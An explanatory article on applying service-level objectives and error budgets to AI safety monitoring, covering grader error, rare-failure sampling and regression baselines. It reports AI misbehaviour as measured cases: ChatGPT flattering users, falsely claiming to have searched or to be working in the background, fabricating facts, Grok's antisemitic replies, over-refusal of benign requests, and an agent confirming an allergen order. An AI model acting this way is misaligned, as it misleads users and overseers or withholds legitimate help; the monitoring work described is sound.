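# Service-level objectives for AI safety metrics and alerts on regressions

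## Service-level objectives and what changes when they measure safety

A service-level objective is a numeric target for how often a service may fail over a stated period. A company might aim, for example, for 99.9% of its website's page requests to succeed in any 30 days. Engineers developed the practice for web servers and databases, where a failure is usually a page that doesn't load or loads too slowly. In principle, an AI developer can apply the same arithmetic to safety by counting the replies that, say, encourage self-harm or leak private data, dividing by the total number of replies, and comparing the result with a target. Few AI developers appear to publish targets of this kind, so most writing on the subject consists of proposals and methods borrowed from web operations.

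The practice comes from Google, which in 2003 put Ben Treynor Sloss, a software engineer, in charge of a production team of seven. Sloss writes in Google's *Introduction* to the field that he ran the team as a software engineer would, hiring people who would rather write a program than repeat an operations task. The team's work grew into the discipline of site reliability engineering, and *Site Reliability Engineering* by Murphy, Beyer and colleagues (2016) brought its methods to a wider public.

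### Indicators, objectives, agreements and budgets

People in the industry often confuse service-level indicators, objectives and agreements. An indicator measures one aspect of the service, such as the share of requests that succeed. An objective is the value the indicator has to reach. An agreement is a contract with users that attaches consequences to the objective. Google's *Service Level Objectives* suggests distinguishing objectives from agreements by asking what happens if the service misses a target. If there is no explicit consequence, the target is almost certainly an objective.

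In its *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, Google Cloud promises business customers 99.5% monthly uptime for its Gemini models. If uptime falls below that, customers can claim back 10% of the month's bill, rising to 25% if uptime is below 99% and 50% if it is below 95%.

Most indicators are ratios of good events to all events, as Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends. Such an indicator runs from 0% to 100%, and the error budget, the share of failures that the objective allows, is 100% minus the objective. Google also separates an indicator's specification, which states what a team wants to know, from its implementation, which is how the team measures it. Two implementations of the same specification can produce different numbers for the same service. If the specification is "the share of home page requests that load within 100 milliseconds",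 a team that uses the server's log will miss every request that never reached the server, while a team that measures in the user's browser will catch those requests but has to build and maintain more machinery.

A service with an objective of 99.9% success over 30 days can be completely down for 43.2 minutes and still meet it. That is a thousandth of the 43,200 minutes in 30 days, and it is the figure in Google's *Availability Table*. If the objective counts requests instead, 1,000 out of a million may fail, and one outage that causes 500 failures uses half the error budget. Google generally prefers to count requests, because a service that runs in data centres around the world is almost never completely down.

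Google usually measures an objective over a rolling window of four weeks. An outage on the last day of a month then still counts on the first day of the next, and using whole weeks gives every window the same number of weekends. Calendar quarters suit planning better, but halfway through a quarter a team can't know exactly how large its budget is, because it doesn't know how many requests are still to come. Teams often set alerts on the burn rate, which is how fast the service is using up its budget.

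### Why teams accept failures

In Treynor Sloss's view, 100% is the wrong target for basically everything, with exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. Google staff credit him with this founding idea in Datadog's talk *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*. A request passes through a laptop, a home network and an internet provider before it reaches the service, and these links fail much more often than the service does. Google's *Embracing Risk* puts the typical error rate of internet providers between 0.01% and 1%, so users can't notice the last thousandth of a percent of the service's reliability. That last step is also expensive, because one increment of reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before it.

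The other reason not to promise zero failures is that a team could keep that promise only by never changing its product. Google found that roughly 70% of its outages came from changes to a running system, such as new features, new configurations and updates.

Developers and operators have long disagreed about how much checking a launch needs, because companies reward developers for shipping quickly and operators for keeping services stable. At companies without an agreed reliability target, the outcome depended largely on who negotiated better. Developers also learned to avoid launch reviews by calling a launch something else, such as an "incremental update".

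An error budget gives both sides a number to work from. Product managers set the objective, the monitoring system measures actual performance, and the difference is the budget that remains. Releases go ahead while some budget remains. Once the service has used it up, releases stop and the engineers work on reliability until the service is back within its objective. Gentler versions slow releases as the budget runs low. Google wants a written policy that sets out these rules and who does what, and wants the product manager, the developers and the reliability engineers to agree to it before anything goes wrong. Google acknowledges that the scheme works only if the reliability team has the authority to stop a launch.

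### When the failure is a harmful reply

A chatbot giving someone dangerous advice is arguably more like anti-lock brakes failing than a web page loading slowly, and people disagree about whether a developer should set an error budget for harm at all. Even if a developer wants to set one, the method can't be applied to safety metrics unchanged.

Web server failures are easy to count because a server that fails to answer a request normally returns a status code in the 500s. The worked example in *Implementing SLOs* counts every response without such a code as a success. AI services have adopted the same convention. Google Cloud's uptime promise for Gemini counts only 500-type errors, with a separate promise about the speed of text generation for customers who reserve capacity. The built-in dashboard that Google Cloud announced for generative models covers usage, latency and error rates. GitLab's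 *AI Gateway* (2025), an incident report on the service behind the company's code completion, describes an error budget that server errors use up. All of these measure whether a reply arrived, not what it contained.

This gap affected many people in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. It mentions no outage or slowdown. Under a definition like Google Cloud's, each of those replies counted as a success if it arrived without a server error. A rise in harmful replies from 10 to 1,000 per million would not have changed the uptime percentage.

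So a grader has to judge the replies. It can be a person, a classifier or another language model, and it makes mistakes. Conventional services have a version of this problem. Google describes a mobile game whose engineers check its stored data against entries with known correct values. That works because each entry has one right value, whereas a question to a chatbot may have thousands of acceptable answers and a few terrible ones. Google also tells reliability engineers to track correctness but says that meeting a target for it is usually not their responsibility, so a safety objective can easily end up with nobody responsible for it.

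Serious failures are also rare, which makes changes in their rate hard to detect. Suppose that one reply in 100,000 is seriously harmful, and that a team grades a random sample of 10,000 replies. The chance that the sample contains no harmful reply is $(1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000}$, or about 90%. If an update doubles the rate, the chance of finding none in a new sample is still about 82%. So about three times in four, the team will find no harmful replies in either sample, even though the rate has doubled. The same doubling is much easier to detect in an availability indicator at 99.9%, because 10,000 requests would contain about 10 failures before the change and 20 after.

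A language model can respond safely to a prompt one time and unsafely the next. The model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or fragments of words), and the software picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models, 20 times each, at different temperatures and with different random seeds. Another language model then labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs. Labels for requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while those for the 15 prompts about self-harm hardly varied.

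These percentages probably overstate how much the models' replies varied, because some of the variation came from the grader. For one model, Larsen found a rate of 32% with one grader and 27% with another. The models were also small, at 7 to 12 billion parameters, and large commercial products may vary less. Even so, an engineer who reruns the prompt from a harmful conversation may get a good reply and conclude that there is nothing to fix, and a test that runs each prompt once can pass by luck.

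Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In Larsen's experiment, 5% to 12% of prompts still changed label at that setting, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* confirms that commercial interfaces also vary at zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) traces much of this variation to servers grouping requests from different users into batches, which means a user's reply can depend very slightly on who else is using the service at that moment. The batch size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a rounding difference is enough to swap the ranking of two candidate tokens with nearly equal scores.

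Finally, an error budget counts failures without weighting them by severity. Google's engineers point out that a four-hour outage every 30 days probably annoys fewer users than a constant error rate of 0.5%, although the two use up roughly the same budget. They also compare two faults in a contacts app. If profile pictures sometimes fail to appear, the team should fix the fault quickly while the app keeps running. If the app shows one user's private contacts to another, taking the entire service down is appropriate, however few people are affected.

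Chatbot failures vary even more in severity. One remedy is to set a separate budget for each kind of failure. *SLOs for Non-Deterministic Systems*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, proposes 10% for irrelevant answers, 5% for factual errors and 0.1% for safety violations, but gives no data to support these numbers. On a million replies, 0.1% allows 1,000 safety violations, the same count as in the ordinary availability example. A developer might tolerate 1,000 mildly insulting replies, but the same budget would also allow 1,000 replies that coach someone through a suicide, which would be a catastrophe.

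### The parts of a deployed product

The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are one component of an AI product. The developer places a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, ahead of each conversation. Tools let the model search the web, run code or look up what it has stored about a user. Serving software runs the model on banks of processors and groups requests into batches. Filters, which are often separate classifiers, check prompts and replies and block some of them. A change to any of these components can cause a regression, which is a worsening too large to be explained by chance or a change in measurement.

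The GPT-4o update changed the model's weights through further training, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ChatGPT's memory tool may have made the flattery worse. OpenAI saw this in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The quickest remedy was to change a third component, the system prompt, which OpenAI edited late on a Sunday night to soften the behaviour. It then spent about 24 hours restoring the old version of the model.

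A system prompt can also cause a safety regression. On 7 July 2025, an update to code upstream of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, restored some discarded instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok began to publish antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before the company switched the bot off, according to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying language model. If that is right, testing the weights alone would not have revealed the problem.

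Changes to how a model is served are subtler. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that changing the batch size, number of processors or processor version can noticeably change a model's responses, especially in models that reason at length before answering. The paper studied accuracy and reproducibility, so how much such changes affect the rate of harmful replies remains an open question.

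Ordinary monitoring can detect when a safety filter makes requests fail, but not when it wrongly lets them through. According to Google Cloud's preliminary account (2026), a configuration change to the safety filtering service for all Gemini models raised error rates for nearly two hours on 27 February 2026. If the change had instead made the filter let everything through, the requests would have succeeded and the error rate would have looked normal.

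## Turning a safety concern into a measured rate

A team that wants to catch a broken safety filter or a badly edited system prompt has to count bad replies, but a concern like "the model encourages self-harm" is too vague to count. The team first has to define encouragement in writing and decide how severe a reply must be to qualify. It also has to choose a unit (a reply, a conversation or a user), a sample of the traffic, a grader and a period. Each choice changes the measured rate, sometimes by more than a real regression would.

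### Writing the definition

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company turned three safety concerns into measured rates: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Staff mapped the types of harm, looked for them in tests, real conversations and user research, and asked outside clinicians to review the definitions. They then changed the model and measured again. OpenAI recorded the definitions in detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe what a sensitive conversation looks like and which replies are ideal or undesired.

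A grading guide for self-harm has to settle cases that reasonable people would label differently, such as a novelist's request for a scene in which a character dies by suicide, or a reply that gives a crisis line number but still answers a question about lethal doses. Unless the guide covers such cases, two graders will report different rates for the same replies. Even the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

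The definition also has to state which part of the output counts. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can contain harmful instructions even when the answer is a refusal. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts unsafe answers separately from replies in which either the reasoning or the answer is unsafe. A company that hides the reasoning from users might reasonably count only answers, but anyone who runs an open model can read both. The paper also records how many replies contain an answer at all, because a missing answer isn't a refusal.

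Graders can also score severity. For training, Latif and colleagues graded replies to harmful requests on a scale from 1 (a refusal or no real help) to 5 (complete help). A team can then keep a separate indicator for each severity level it would treat differently, so that common mild failures don't hide a rise in severe ones.

### What to count

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For emotional reliance, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. OpenAI called these its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially. The user rate divided by the message rate equals the average number of messages per user divided by the average number of flagged messages per affected user. These rates measure how often users are in distress rather than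 how often ChatGPT responds badly, but the choice of unit affects a failure rate in the same way.

The suicide figures, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, are harder to compare because they differ in definition as well as unit. The user figure covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the same estimates to head counts. With about 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The categories overlap, so the counts can't be added to get a total.

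A rate per reply is usually better for detecting a change in the model, because it doesn't depend on how much each person chats. A rate per user is better for estimating how many people a failure reaches, but it depends on the length of the reporting period. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 replies are harmful and the failures are spread at random. Someone who receives 50 replies in a week has a 0.5% chance of seeing at least one, and someone who receives 200 has a 2% chance. So the share of affected users rises if people chat more, or if the team reports monthly instead of weekly, even though the model hasn't changed.

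The team also has to decide what to divide by. Suppose that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking and that the chatbot responds badly to 2% of those. The overall rate is then one bad reply per 100,000. If the share of such messages doubles, the overall rate doubles while the 2% stays the same. The overall rate measures how much harm is occurring, and the 2% measures how well the model handles these conversations. To measure the 2%, the team needs another classifier to find the suicidal messages, which will make its own mistakes.

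Some failures aren't visible in any single reply. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's ordering agent for food and drink brands, using generated conversations with five to nine customer messages each. In one, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions having just realised they are allergic to dairy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. To judge whether the agent behaved safely, a grader has to compare the allergy with the items the customer chose earlier and with what the agent then did. A grader that scores only the last reply may see only a polite confirmation. The unit of measurement for an agent should therefore probably be the whole task, although whole tasks take longer to grade and there are fewer of them.

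### Choosing the sample

The simplest rule is to draw replies uniformly at random, but the team rarely has access to all the traffic. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with file attachments, and they acknowledge that their rates best describe the traffic that remained. Excluding temporary chats matters for a self-harm indicator, because people may well prefer them for the conversations it is supposed to cover.

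Because serious failures are rare, uniform samples must be very large to catch them. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) calculate in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that a failure must occur in about 0.003% of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000.

Pinterest measures the share of views on its site that go to posts violating a given policy, and it chooses which posts to sample so as to get more information from each label. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Existing safety classifiers give each post a risk score, and posts with more views or higher scores are more likely to enter that day's sample. The team then weights each post by the inverse of its chance of selection. If a high-scoring post was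 20 times as likely to be drawn as another post with the same number of views, each of its views counts for a twentieth as much.

Because of this weighting, a poor risk score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. Every post must have some chance of selection, so Pinterest assigns the day's median score to posts without one. For three policies, the method raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Favoring high-scoring posts too strongly can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, drawing posts in proportion to the fourth power of the score gave a confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because the estimate then depended on a few posts with huge weights.

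The method is not specific to social media posts. Williams and colleagues suggest future work applying a similar approach to very rare chatbot failures.

### Hard prompts and real traffic

Developers also deal with rarity by testing models on prompts chosen to provoke failures. OpenAI built a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each of its three mental-health concerns. On the suicide and self-harm set, an automated grader found that the updated GPT-5 complied with the guide 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic because it chose the conversations for their difficulty, so the result doesn't mean that ChatGPT responds badly to 9% of suicidal users.

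The size of an improvement also depends on which conversations a team measures. The table compares OpenAI's estimates for real traffic with the reductions implied by its scores on hard conversations.

| Concern | Fall in undesired replies, real traffic | Fall in undesired replies, hard conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% (from 73% of replies to 8%) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) |
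| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) |

For suicide and self-harm, the real-traffic figure also reflects other safeguards that OpenAI introduced around the same time.

A model's measured unsafe rate also depends on the set of hard prompts. Latif and colleagues tested one version of OLMo 3, an open model, on two public collections of harmful requests with the same grader. The model gave unsafe answers to 3.9% of the requests in one collection and 9.8% in the other.

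Hard prompts may not even show whether disallowed content is becoming more or less common in real use. Williams and colleagues examined 13 cases in which the real rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between versions of GPT-5. OpenAI's hard prompts, which earlier models had handled badly, predicted the direction of the change correctly in 7 cases, about what chance would give. Replaying recent real conversations with the new model predicted it correctly in 12. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a better score on hard prompts predicts a lower rate in real use.

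Hard prompts are still better for testing situations that a random sample almost never contains. If one user in ten million asks for help with a biological weapon, the prevalence of failures will be close to zero whether the model refuses or complies, so a developer can only find out which it does by testing it deliberately. Prevalence measures how often ordinary users run into a failure, which is what a service-level objective is normally meant to limit.

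### Counting wrongful refusals

A model that refuses every request will score perfectly on every harm indicator. Latif and colleagues mention a milder case, Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, a set of models whose developers added examples of safe behaviour to the training data. This made the models safer, but they also refused too many benign requests. A harm indicator therefore needs to be paired with an over-refusal indicator, which measures how often the model declines requests it should have answered.

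The over-refusal indicator needs its own denominator. Most requests are clearly harmless and almost never refused, so a rate across all requests would be tiny and would barely change. It is more informative to sample borderline requests, such as a nurse asking about overdose thresholds or a teenager asking how to help a suicidal friend. Suppose that a stricter filter halves harmful replies from 10 to 5 per 100,000 but raises wrongful refusals from 1% to 4% of borderline requests. A team that tracks only harmful replies would count this as a success, even though the product now wrongly refuses 30,000 more of every million borderline requests.

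The reward that Latif and colleagues used in training has the same two sides. It was higher when the model withheld help on a harmful request or gave a useful answer to a benign one, and it was zero whenever the answer was missing.

In conversations about self-harm, a refusal can be the failure. If someone writes that they want to die and the chatbot replies that it can't discuss this, a grader that checks only for harmful instructions will mark the reply as safe. OpenAI wants its models to respond with empathy and point people to professional help, so such a reply would presumably count as undesired under its guides.

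### How grader error hides a doubling

A grader can miss harmful replies, and it can flag harmless ones. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it leaves alone, so its false-positive rate is 100% minus its specificity. The share of replies that the grader flags combines the correct flags with the false ones:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

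Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

A grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would be very good by current standards. Suppose such a grader is used on a model's replies, and an update doubles the rate of harmful replies from 10 to 20 per 100,000.

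| Per 100,000 replies | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 10 | 20 |
| Harmful replies that the grader flags | 9 | 18 |
| Harmless replies that the grader flags | 100 | 100 |
| All flagged replies | 109 | 118 |

The number of harmful replies has doubled, but the number on the team's dashboard has risen by only 8% because more than 90% of the flags before the update were false.

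False positives matter so much here because there are 10,000 times as many harmless replies as harmful ones. Raising the sensitivity from 90% to 100% would add one flag per 100,000 replies, while halving the false-positive rate would remove 50. Pinterest has the same problem, and Dobi and colleagues tune their grader's instructions to reduce false positives first, as long as it still finds enough violations. They publish uncorrected rates by default and apply the correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the observed rate. In the example above, the false-positive rate is about 92% of the observed rate.

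### Estimating the grader's errors

The correction recovers the true rate exactly if the team knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity. For example, it converts an observed rate of 109 per 100,000 to a true rate of 10 per 100,000. In practice, the team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from replies that people have also labelled, and for rare failures it needs an enormous number of them.

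Suppose people label 10,000 harmless replies and find that the grader flagged 10 of them. The estimated false-positive rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.05% and 0.18%. The corrected rate of harmful replies would be about 68 per 100,000 at the low end of this range and negative at the high end, where the team would have to report it as zero. To estimate the false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label nearly 400,000 harmless replies. The team needs this precision because a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.11% produces about 10 extra flags per 100,000 replies, roughly as many as the doubling did. A provider's update to the grader could easily cause a rise of that size.

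Lee and colleagues derive a confidence interval that includes both this uncertainty and chance variation in the sample. They also show how to divide the labelling work by first having people label a small pilot set, for example 10 good and 10 bad replies, then using the results to decide how many more of each to collect. When failures are rare, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, so most of the labels should go to harmless replies, although many teams would instinctively collect as many harmful examples as possible.

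*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a comparison of human and AI reviews of scientific papers, used a language model to judge whether pairs of review comments made similar points. It corrected the result with 164 labelled pairs, which gives an idea of the size of a typical calibration set. The grader correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The analysis followed good practice by resampling the papers and the two error rates 10,000 times to obtain its intervals. But three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. That range would be useless for measuring harm that occurs once in 10,000 replies, although it may be fine for something that happens in a third of cases.

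One alternative to this formula, PPI++, starts from the failure rate in a sample that people have labelled, then adjusts it by how much the grader's results on the full sample differ from its results on the labelled one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that PPI++ copes better with weak graders. Rare failures are still a problem, though, because in the example above 10,000 labelled replies would contain only one harmful reply on average.

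### When the correction misleads

Lee and colleagues argue that a team can reuse its estimates of the grader's errors when the mix of good and bad replies changes, as long as those errors depend only on whether a reply is really good or bad. Fiedler objects that the errors may also depend on which model wrote the reply. This matters for regressions because a team comparing two versions of a model will be tempted to calibrate the grader once and use the result for both.

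Fiedler tested this with exam questions, using one language model to grade the answers of two others. He measures a grader's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. In biology, one grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers but 0.09 on the other's. In his most severe case, the correction with a shared calibration made the better model look worse, with apparent confidence. He recommends measuring the grader's quality separately for each model and distrusting a shared calibration if the two values clearly differ.

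These graders judged whether exam answers were right or wrong, and they were much weaker than the grader in the worked case, which scores 0.9 on Fiedler's measure. But a high score isn't enough when failures are rare, and even that grader hid a doubling of the failure rate.

The correction fails when a grader flags nothing. If the observed rate is zero and the grader never raises a false alarm, the formula estimates the true rate as zero, whatever the grader's sensitivity. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated grader for Zhang and colleagues' ordering agent reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

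The underlying language model had flagged many of the problems, writing notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these, 114 described faults in the cart or in order confirmation, and the grader scored 113 of them under "brand voice". The scoring sheet's only other categories were the customer's intent and personalisation, so it had no place to record a safety problem. The notes and scores didn't affect the check, because its developers had made it fail only when the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule.

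In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) collected 36 publicly documented failures of AI and other automated systems and classed 53% of them as silent, meaning that monitoring looked normal while the system was failing. Incidents that become public aren't a random sample, so the percentage may not hold for AI products in general.

### Adding human review

For rare failures, having people check the flagged replies usually takes less work than correcting the total afterwards. In the worked case, reviewers would read 109 of every 100,000 replies and confirm 9 before the update, then read 118 and confirm 18 after it, so the confirmed count would double with the true failure rate. A sample of 100,000 is still too small to rule out chance, but with a million replies the reviewers would confirm about 90 before the update and 180 after it.

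It is acceptable for a grader to flag too much if it only selects replies for human review. OpenAI notes that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations. But the reviewers will never see the harmful replies that the grader misses. In the worked case, there is one such reply per 100,000 before the update, far too few to find by reading unflagged replies at random. Sampling by risk score, as Pinterest does, gives people a better chance of finding them.

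Before Pinterest starts publishing a metric, it compares the language model's labels with the majority vote of three people. Afterwards, people label a random part of each daily sample, and the team regularly retests the model on new examples labelled by policy experts. When violations are rare, false positives inflate the measured rate, so the team checks a sudden rise before accepting it as real. It reruns the model on the same posts and sends those that contribute most to the rise to experts. The false positives they find are usually borderline posts rather than harmless ones.

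Human reviewers also make mistakes. In another batch from the ordering agent, they raised 147 suspected problems, and a second check designed to refute each one confirmed only 85.

### Finding failures that nobody has defined

A team can only define failures it has thought of. OpenAI's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, January 2026) describes a way to look for others by examining how users react. Language models searched past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse. They then judged whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, quoted the evidence, and grouped similar cases. They also scored severity from 0 to 7.

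Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background and deliver a result later, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours. In another, it ended eight replies in a row by asking whether it should go on, when it could have taken the next step. A grader that looked at each reply separately would have found little wrong.

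In tests against human experts' labels, GPT-5 found more of the real problems than OpenAI's earlier models o3 and o1, and its severity scores were closer to the experts' scores.

The search selects for unhappy users, so the share of failures among these conversations doesn't show how common they are overall. To get an indicator, the team has to write a definition of the new failure and run a grader over a representative sample. Williams and colleagues add each new failure type of interest to their list and then freeze the grader's instructions, so that later measurements use the same rules. One type on the list is "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI later measured it at 35 per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.4's real traffic.

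Sheahan and Carroll list 19 failure types that OpenAI tracks. Eleven concern disallowed content, including self-harm and extremism, and eight concern misconduct such as fabricating facts, lying about tools and promising background work. For some types of misconduct, OpenAI's graders read the model's private reasoning, which outside researchers usually can't see. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld this reasoning from the grader, the error in their estimates for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, while the average error across all types of misconduct rose only slightly.

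Teams that look for failures by starting from unhappy users will tend to miss the failures people enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery, for which OpenAI had no indicator.

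## Choosing the baseline for model behaviour

A team needs an earlier or reference rate to tell whether a failure rate is a regression, and the choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. Williams and colleagues applied the same graders to ChatGPT traffic from four versions of GPT-5. With GPT-5.4, 63.4 of every 100,000 turns contained disallowed harassment. That rate was 13% higher than its predecessor GPT-5.2's, 10% lower than GPT-5.1's, and nearly double the original GPT-5's.

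| Disallowed content per 100,000 turns | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 against GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 against GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 | +13% | +98% |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 | +119% | +242% |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 | +24% | +59% |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 | +20% | +78% |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 | −14% | −63% |

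The harassment rate for the original GPT-5 is based on about 64 failures, so chance is unlikely to explain the doubling. But the samples come from different months, and OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT during that time, so the table doesn't show how much of each change came from the models.

### What to compare a new rate with

The easiest baseline is the previous model's rate in production, because the team has already measured it. It is also a hard forecast to beat, as the section on testing before release explains. But the new model serves different users under different settings, perhaps with a different grader, and the team can't tell which of these changed the rate.

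Rerunning the previous model on the same prompts as the new one removes most of those differences. The team has to keep the old weights and the software that runs them, and pay to generate replies from both models. A rerun also can't fully recreate the original conditions, because web searches now return different pages and a user's files may be gone. To measure this gap, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own past conversations, then compared the failure rates with those of the original replies. Such mismatches were the main source of their largest forecasting errors. So a team should compare the new model's failure rate with the old model's rate in the rerun, not with the old model's rate in production.

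A team can also compare this week with the average of the last few weeks. This rolling window doesn't require an old model, and it adjusts when the seasons or the users change. Unfortunately, it also adjusts to a worsening model, so it can hide a gradual regression.

A fixed reference system is a model that the team keeps unchanged, such as one of its own older versions or an open model with downloadable weights. It works as a control. If its score moves between March and June, something other than the model under test has changed. A reference gets less useful with age because almost any new version will eventually beat it, even one much worse than its predecessor.

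Comparing a system with human performance tests whether it is good enough to do a job that people do now. A developer could ask crisis counsellors to answer the same messages as the chatbot and have a grader score both sets of replies without knowing which is which. The result depends on which counsellors the developer picks, because experts often disagree about what a good reply is, as OpenAI's clinicians did. A human baseline is also a poor basis for regression alerts. If counsellors respond badly to 4% of messages and the chatbot to 1%, the chatbot's rate could triple to 3% and still be lower than the counsellors'.

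### How small declines add up

A comparison with the previous version usually has a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening that the team will accept as "no worse". If the margin is 10% and each release raises the rate of harmful replies by exactly 10%, every release passes, but the rate is $1.1^5 \approx 1.61$ times its starting value after five releases and 2.6 times after ten.

The figures for violent content in the table have this pattern. The rate rose by 47%, then by 1%, then by 20%. A team with a margin of 50% would have accepted every step and ended 78% above where it began. (The first rate rests on only about 15 failures, so the true total could be quite different.)

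A team that accepts no worsening at all can still miss small regressions. If the old version produced 100 failures in a sample and the new one produces 110 in a sample of the same size, the difference could easily be due to chance. Five real rises of 10% in a row could each go undetected.

Rolling windows have a similar weakness. Suppose the rate of harmful replies grows by 2% every week and the team compares each week with the average of the previous four. Each new week will be only about 5% above its baseline, which looks like noise, even though the rate will be 2.8 times as high after a year.

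Sudden regressions fade from a rolling comparison too. If the rate doubles overnight and stays there, it is 100% above the baseline in the first week, 60% in the second, 33% in the third and 14% in the fourth. In the fifth week the difference is zero, because the baseline now consists entirely of weeks at the doubled rate.

This differs from the four-week window in which Google measures an objective, because that window moves forward while the target stays fixed. A rate that creeps upwards will eventually cross a fixed target. For the same reason, a team that compares each release with its predecessor should also compare it with a fixed older version, and limit the total worsening since that version.

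### How much rates vary within one release

Whether a change in a failure rate is unusual depends on how much the rate varies while the same model is deployed. Williams and colleagues measured this variation for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They calculated a weekly rate for each type of failure, leaving out weeks with less than half the median sample size, and expressed each change as a factor, so a rise from 10 to 15 and a fall from 15 to 10 both count as 1.5. They then compared the variation within each deployment with the change from one deployment to the next.

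The median week-to-week variation in rates within a deployment was larger than the median variation when OpenAI replaced one deployed model with the next. Above the 75th percentile, the variation between models was larger.

Williams and colleagues warn that system-prompt updates and other adjustments during each deployment confound this result. Some of the weekly variation may therefore reflect changes to the product, not just changes in what users asked. This matters when determining whether the model is responsible, but it matters less for protecting users, because a worse system prompt is also a regression.

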